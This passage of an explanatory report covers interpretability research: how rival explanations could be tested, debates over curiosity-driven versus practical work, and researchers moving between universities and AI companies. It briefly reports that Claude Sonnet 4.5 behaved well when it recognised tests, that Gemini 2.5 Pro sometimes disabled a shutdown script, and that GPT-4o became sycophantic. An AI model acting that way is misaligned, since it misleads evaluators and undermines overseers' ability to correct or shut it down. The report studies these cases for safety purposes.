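### Experiments that could decide between the units

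Researchers could compare the two explanations by replacing the model's real activations with the values each one predicts. MIT did this with its periodic formulas. For the Technion's rules, researchers could set each neuron to a fixed value when its rule applies and to its average otherwise. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same sums, give both explanations the same number of adjustable parameters, and test them on sums not used for fitting. If the rules preserved as much accuracy as the formulas, the finer periodic pattern would add little to the explanation.

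The accounts also predict different results from an intervention. If the model relies on a circle with period 10, turning that circle by 36 degrees should raise the last digit of the answer by one, whatever the sum. If the model relies on a collection of independent rules, there is no reason to expect such a regular change. Feucht and colleagues' steering experiment comes close to this test, but a convincing version would have to work without enlarging the signal tenfold.

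For SAEs, the comparison should start with concepts defined by people, not descriptions taken from the SAE. Researchers would give each method the same labelled examples, then test single features, groups of features and directly learned directions on new texts. They should also measure how much an intervention changes unrelated concepts, since a direction can steer well while mixing several variables. For onion codes, they could try to change one item in a stored sequence while leaving the others intact. They should prefer a nonlinear description only if it predicts such changes on new sequences better than a flat subspace does, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible description can fit almost anything.

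## Should interpretability be judged by understanding or by usefulness?

A complete account of how Llama adds two numbers would be a scientific achievement, but it might not help anyone build or check a model. Some researchers think the workings of neural networks are worth knowing for their own sake. Others think a field this large should already be changing what people do with AI. Several prominent researchers set out their views in 2025, and most wanted some combination of understanding and usefulness.

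### Bau's defence of curiosity

At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, Bau responded to a blog post in which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for more practical work. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen were already grinding fine glass into spectacles. In 1609, Galileo used the same glass to improve a Dutch spyglass. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because his telescope showed distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons around Jupiter.

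Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. People have had only the human mind as a clear example of rational thought. A language model is another, and people can take it apart and inspect every calculation.

He also has practical aims. His lab works on detecting when a model's output differs from what the model represents internally, and on helping people learn from AI. He considers the latter his lab's most important goal and thinks researchers do too little work on it.

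On his academic home page, Bau calls the structure of networks "a grand and fundamental research question with many practical implications". He also told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025 that he cares about transparency because people are responsible for the systems they make. NDIF supports transparency by letting outside scientists examine large open models.

The Galileo story is a weak argument on its own, because Bau chose a case that ended well, and one success doesn't show how often curiosity leads nowhere. Galileo also depended on a practical trade for his lenses. One reader objected that Galileo was trying to answer the great questions of his time rather than indulging idle curiosity. Bau agreed, revised the essay and added that some questions are more important than others.

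### Potts wants deeper theory and better models

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the objections he hears most often. Some sceptics think neural networks are too complex to explain. Potts answers that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up trying to understand those. Others think engineers need results rather than theories, which he compares to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics.

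He also credits interpretability with several improvements. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Stanford's own work on causal abstraction led to ReFT.

Potts is much less satisfied with the field's record on safety, where he says he still lacks a success story. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an analysis of activations.

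He uses "interpretability" more broadly when discussing improving models than when discussing safety. In defending the field's record on improvements, he counts informal studies of how networks behave, including those that led to better ways of encoding word position. The informal analysis of GPT-4o would also count as interpretability by that standard. His list of improvements would be shorter if he applied the stricter standard he uses for safety.

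If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. He advises the field to deepen its theory, study phenomena that people care about, improve more models and broaden its focus beyond safety.

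### What a finding lets someone do

Researchers from the Technion and Tel Aviv University helped organise a workshop on "actionable interpretability" at ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference. Some of them later wrote a position paper with colleagues including Naomi Saphra and Northeastern's Byron Wallace. The paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al.), calls a study actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability.

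They rate studies on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action they recommend, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works. Geva's account of MLP layers as key-value memories rates low on both, because it recommended nothing specific. But it helped to inspire model-editing methods such as ROME, which rate high on both.

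This example also supports Bau's view, because the useful method depended on earlier work that had no application. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is essential, but they want researchers to keep track of what it makes possible and to stop "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A steering method, for instance, should have to beat prompting and ordinary fine-tuning.

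They admit that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives. Even at the 2025 workshop, 21.8% of submissions were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Belinkov similarly acknowledged in a talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, that language models still have many problems that interpretability has not solved. Wallace taught a graduate course on the subject at Northeastern University in 2026. According to its syllabus, *Actionable Interpretability*, students assigned to review a paper had to either argue for it or criticise it, and the readings included studies in which explanations failed to help people.

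In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that the field already has the framework it needs. In decision theory, the value of information is the difference between the expected result of the best decision with it and that of the best decision without it.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A model gives the right answer 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer is worth 10 points, accepting a wrong one costs 30, and sending any answer to an expert is worth 5. Accepting everything yields an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it is better to send everything to the expert for 5. Suppose a probe flags three quarters of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, and only flagged answers go to the expert. The average becomes

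$$0.72 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 30 + 0.23 \times 5 = 6.85$$

A simpler detector that uses only the model's output might flag 60% of the wrong answers and the same tenth of the right ones, for an average of 5.8 points per answer. Looking inside the model would then add 1.05 points per answer, not the full 1.85. If a wrong answer lost only 3 points, the probe's advantage over the simpler detector would shrink to 0.24. The same finding can therefore be much more useful in a hospital, where wrong answers do more harm, than in a trivia game.

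### The pragmatic and ambitious approaches

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of their 2026 ICML workshop to encourage debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. The pragmatic position comes from Nanda's team, which had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), the team explains why it gave up that aim. It now aims to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well.

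Under this approach, a researcher starts with a real problem that matters for that goal. Since the problem usually concerns future models, the researcher chooses a measurable task on today's models as a proxy and tries the simplest methods first. The researcher can also explore out of curiosity for a limited time, often two weeks, but should then use the findings to achieve something on a proxy task.

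Nanda's team takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, but the model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to write them. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction. Subtracting the direction could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though the team doubts it.

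In another case, looking inside the model was unnecessary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The pragmatic standard is demanding for universities because Nanda's team doesn't consider GPT-2 small a generally useful model to study. Much of the circuit research at the Technion, Brown and Amsterdam used that model. Nanda's team accepts that projects on such models can be good but expects a stronger argument for why the results would matter elsewhere.

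The ambitious aim is to understand fully how neural networks work. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (Gao, 2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on when several hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Potts makes the academic case that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists and that deep causal theories always lead to transformative techniques. "Always" is too strong, because even a correct theory may be finished only after people have stopped using the model it describes.

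The two approaches overlap. Nanda's team accepts predicting the result of an intervention as a proxy task, provided that understanding the phenomenon serves the larger goal. Stanford's interchange interventions already test such predictions. Nanda's team also thinks some researchers should pursue basic science, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. The two approaches differ mainly on which problems deserve attention and how long to pursue an idea without a practical result.

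### Comparing university findings with simpler methods

Harvard's intervention to make models more truthful is a good case for judging usefulness because the researchers also tried prompting. On LLaMA-7B, putting a few examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention, and combining the two scored only 1.9 percentage points higher than prompting alone. Prompting was also the best steering method in AxBench.

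The case for usefulness is stronger when the task is to diagnose a model's errors. On trivia and mathematics, the Technion's probes for Mistral detected wrong answers better than methods that used only the model's output. However, the probes were trained on answers that the researchers had marked right or wrong, while the other methods needed no such training. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same marked answers but given only the text. The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of task, so users would need new labels for each one.

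Orgad and colleagues suggest using error detectors to decide which questions to pass to a better model. They cite a system that matched GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by up to 98%. This shows how valuable good routing can be, but not that it requires a detector with access to the model's internals.

The evidence is thinner for medical diagnosis. Hiba Ahsan, Bau, Wallace and colleagues studied demographic bias in language models for healthcare. Orgad and colleagues cite this work as a sign that activation patching may reveal when a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details. A simple alternative is to change the patient's stated sex or race in the record and see whether the prediction changes. Patching would be more useful if it found a bias that this test missed, or let developers remove one without making the model less accurate.

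The most impressive figure in the position paper comes from robotics. Christopher Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model, to find demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. They achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. But influence functions connect a model's behaviour to its training data without explaining the computation in between, so the result supports interpretability in the broad sense more than it supports research on circuits or features.

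### Interpretability and the natural sciences

In science, an explanation of a model could itself be the useful result. If a model predicts something that scientists cannot, learning how it does so might teach them something about the world. The closest example that Orgad and colleagues give is from chess, where Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and used them to teach grandmasters. Bau considers this work very important. To measure how much the concepts helped, researchers would need to compare these players with others who studied AlphaZero's moves without being taught the concepts.

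The third New England workshop, in August 2026, included a panel of professors on what interpretability can do for the natural sciences and what it can learn from them. Boston University reports that speakers discussed throughout the day whether interpretability is itself a science. The Enigma Project, a neuroscience and AI initiative at Stanford, was one of the two sponsors. The university's account describes a discussion of possibilities and mentions no discovery in the natural sciences.

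Some interpretability researchers are starting to work with people from other fields. In spring 2026, Bau's lab ran a course in which doctoral students from other fields joined computer scientists to study how language models encode concepts from those fields, according to Northeastern University (2026). Saphra has also begun working with natural and social scientists. A concept found in a model would still need a test outside the model, such as an experiment whose result the concept predicts and existing theory does not.

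### What record would change each side's mind

Potts has said he would be convinced by a safety success in which advanced interpretability played a meaningful part in dealing with a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy. The Sonnet 4.5 audit comes close, since researchers used the model's internals to expose behaviour that the original tests had missed. But by Nanda's team's own classification, the steering used in the audit was a way to control the model rather than to understand it. In a clearer case, researchers would explain a mechanism, use that explanation to predict an unknown failure, and then confirm the failure through testing.

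Pragmatic researchers should become more ambitious if detailed explanations repeatedly beat prompting, probes and simple steering on tasks that someone else chose in advance. Nanda's team says it would welcome complex methods that verifiably work. The comparisons would have to include the work required to find the explanation and any failed attempts.

Defenders of curiosity-driven research need stronger evidence than a list of past successes. Researchers could classify all the interpretability papers from one year by whether they began with a practical problem, then trace what came of them a decade later. If the most useful methods mostly came from work like Geva's, with no application in view, Bau's position would be much stronger. There would be less reason to protect curiosity-driven research if practical projects produced both the better tools and the deeper theories.

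Nanda's team favours practical work partly because it thinks AGI could arrive soon, so ten years may be too long to wait. Someone who expects AGI to take decades has more reason to fund basic research, even if they agree with the team about what interpretability has achieved so far.

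## How people moved between universities and AI companies

Many of the people in this debate have worked together. Several researchers from the university groups now work at Anthropic or at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up in San Francisco. Such moves could merge the groups' traditions, because people take their methods with them. The moves could also weaken the universities, which lose researchers they spent years training.

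### Who went where

Bau created a chat service and led a redesign of image search at Google before he moved to academia, and he began studying neural networks only as a doctoral student at MIT. His years in industry may have been more useful for NDIF, which is a large online service as well as a research project. More recently, Mor Geva moved to Tel Aviv University from Google DeepMind, where she worked on factual recall.

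More of the known moves have been from universities to companies than the reverse. Three postdocs have left Bau's lab. Samuel Marks went to Anthropic, and Chris Wendler, who had come from EPFL in Lausanne, went to the AI company World Labs. Aaron Mueller became a professor at Boston University.

Marks took part in the summer 2022 session of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, then finished a doctorate in pure mathematics at Harvard in May 2023 and joined Bau. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*. Wes Gurnee, who looked for a map of the world in Llama 2, took a similar route. He worked under Neel Nanda in the following winter's session, finished his doctorate at MIT and joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. Mentors in the AI safety community helped train both men before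 they did their best-known university work.

Goodfire hired from three other groups. In autumn 2025, it announced a fellowship whose supervisors included Jack Merullo from Brown, Atticus Geiger from Stanford and Ekdeep Singh Lubana from Harvard. Between Stanford and Goodfire, Geiger ran a non-profit research group, which he started in October 2023 with a grant from Open Philanthropy. The group worked remotely and took interns from several countries. Lubana probably moved straight from Harvard, since NEMI (2025) still listed him there when he spoke at the New England workshop in August 2025.

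Other researchers moved between universities. Gabriele Sarti, formerly at Groningen, is now a postdoc with Bau. Naomi Saphra, who had earlier worked at Google, was due to join Mueller on the Boston University faculty in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Naomi Saphra*. Boston University hosted the New England workshop that summer, so at least one new centre has formed as people left the older ones.

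### What four of them took along

Geiger's method, causal abstraction, hardly changed. In a recording from Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*, he teaches causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions and distributed alignment search (DAS). He ends with the lookback paper, a study he wrote with Bau's group on how models track beliefs. *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, his slides for a 2026 Stanford course, opens with Saphra and Wiegreffe's four meanings of "mechanistic", introducing students to the old dispute over the word.

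At Brown, Merullo studied whether a model uses the same circuit for different tasks, and he continued this line of work at Goodfire. His Goodfire lecture is about "computational motifs", mechanisms that recur across models, tasks and circuits, and he spends about 36 minutes of it on the Mary and John circuit. At Goodfire he also studies how to tell whether a model has memorised its training data or learned something more general. This interest may also have begun at Brown, since ML Anthology's *Merullo, Jack* lists a 2025 paper, written with Pavlick and others, on controlling whether a model relies on its prompt or on what its weights store.

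Marks continued to work on the same question at Anthropic, but with a wider range of methods. At Northeastern he had looked for a direction that represents truth and built circuits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. His team at Anthropic tries to judge AI systems by the processes behind their behaviour, for instance by detecting lies that are hard to recognise from the output, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*. The team also uses methods that don't examine the model's internals, such as better ways of questioning it about its motives.

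Marks's posts suggest that how he judged interpretability changed too. In 2024, he posted about two ways to evaluate SAEs, one of which used models trained on board games. By March 2025, he was writing about practical applications as a way to validate progress, which is close to the pragmatic position of Nanda's team. Anthropic may not have caused the change, because before August 2024 he had already posted about telling apart classifiers that behave identically, which he presented as a test problem for using interpretability to oversee AI systems.

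Gurnee's research changed the most. For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could read only $k$ neurons and varied $k$ to learn how many neurons represent a feature. At Anthropic he was one of 27 people who wrote *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which traces how features combine to produce an output. He moved from studying where a model represents something to studying how the model uses it. The company's approach seems to have influenced him more than his university work influenced the company.

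The tracing method has since spread beyond Anthropic. Goodfire reproduced it on GPT-2 small, a model that many university groups have studied. The circuit-tracer library, a collaboration between Amsterdam and Anthropic, lets other researchers use the method.

### Who writes papers together

Co-authorship is another measure of how far the groups have merged. Members of Bau's lab wrote the lookback paper with Belinkov from the Technion, Tamar Rott Shaham from MIT and Geiger. According to NEMI, its first author, Nikhil Prakash, presented a poster on how language models bind human beliefs at the August 2024 workshop. The poster was probably an early version of the same project, and Geiger was still at his non-profit group in January 2025. Goodfire later used the lookback paper and *Talking Heads*, Merullo's paper from Brown, as examples of its own research directions. By hiring Geiger and Merullo,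 Goodfire acquired research programmes that other institutions had started.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, is a much broader collaboration. At least eight of its 29 authors were at universities, including Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv, and five were at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had the most authors, with six. One of the six was the first author, Lee Sharkey, who was at Goodfire by August 2025. Geiger is also at Goodfire, as is another of the paper's authors, Tom McGrath. According to MATS's *Thomas McGrath*, he left DeepMind in late 2023 and co-founded the company.

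Some collaborations between universities and companies continue. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) objected in the conference paper *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers usually evaluate features one at a time and assume that the underlying concepts are independent. Their co-author Lubana had criticised the hidden assumptions of SAEs while at Harvard. Geiger has also written a paper with Geva on how models retrieve linked items from a prompt, according to ML Anthology's *Geiger, Atticus*. The 2026 study of how Llama adds numbers was another collaboration.

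The university groups were already working together before most of these moves. In 2020, Bau, Belinkov, Andreas and others organised a short course at MIT on the internal structure of neural networks. In 2024, Bau, Belinkov, Andreas and Wattenberg published a study of more than 40 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, and found that a model often gets from one to the other by a nearly linear operation. Bau also served on Merullo's doctoral committee at Brown.

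### Courses, fellowships and meetings

Stanford's interpretability course, first taught in spring 2026, shows how close the ties between universities and AI companies have become. Icard and Geiger were among the instructors, and Potts, Bau, Saphra, Merullo, Nanda and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave guest lectures. The organisers received more than 200 applications, far more than they had expected, and enlarged the class as far as staff and computing resources allowed. Goodfire provided an instructor and a course manager, which helped Stanford teach more students than it might have managed alone.

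Fellowships bring people into the companies for a few months. Goodfire's fellows work full-time in its San Francisco office for three months, each with a senior researcher, and the best can stay on permanently. Anthropic's larger programme covers AI safety research broadly, including interpretability. Anthropic reports that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% published work from their four months there. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. Applicants don't need a doctorate, so some may skip university research altogether.

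The companies also invite academics who disagree with them. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic held a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" for researchers from universities and industry, and asked participants for short discussion papers. Potts wrote his essay on sceptical views, which criticises the field's record on safety, for this meeting. Bau gave talks at both companies that year. In March 2025, he and McGrath also helped write a paper advising the White House to support interpretability and standards for transparency.

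However, the two hosts were financially linked. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire also co-sponsored the 2026 New England workshop. There is no sign that the money affected what academics said at these events, but companies now pay for some of the events where researchers discuss the field's priorities.

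### Do the companies give back what they take?

The strongest argument that companies drain universities is that they hire away researchers. Northeastern, MIT, Brown, Stanford and Harvard have each lost at least one researcher who had written some of their group's main papers. A company can hire someone after a university has paid for years of training, and it also gets a research programme. The university loses someone who might have become a professor and supervised doctoral students for decades. A fellowship of three or four months is no substitute for a doctorate, particularly for slow work such as the theory of causal abstraction.

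AI companies have more resources than universities, which makes it harder for universities to keep people. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 over four months. At that rate, computing for 200 fellows would cost about $12 million, though earlier cohorts may have received a different amount. NDIF's public grant was $9 million. Goodfire raised $50 million in one round less than a year after its founding.

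The opposing argument is stronger when it concerns methods. Causal abstraction remained at Stanford after Geiger left, because Icard and Potts still work there and Geiger came back to teach. Goodfire published his lectures and Merullo's, and anyone can use the circuit-tracing software. Researchers at companies also still write papers with their former colleagues. A university can therefore keep a researcher's ideas after the researcher leaves, if somebody remains to teach them and the company continues to publish.

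That last condition depends on the company. A professor can usually decide to publish a result or study an unfashionable question, while a company employee may need permission. Universities can count on their own staff more than on companies staying as open as they are now. NDIF only partly protects universities against companies becoming less open, because it cannot host closed models.

On balance, the known moves suggest a merger of methods more than a collapse of university research, but they are less reassuring about who will supervise the next generation of researchers. Boston University's two new hires are a gain for universities as a whole, but both came from other universities.

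This sample is too small to estimate the rate at which people leave universities. It includes only researchers prominent enough to have public profiles, so it probably misses those who left research or took less visible jobs. Bau's CV lists later employers for his three former postdocs but for none of the 11 doctoral students it names, some of whom are still studying. The sample also can't show what the people who left would have done otherwise. Some might never have found a permanent university post, in which case joining a company kept them in the field. Papers published after a move are uncertain evidence of continuing collaboration, because research can take a year or more to appear and may have begun before the move.
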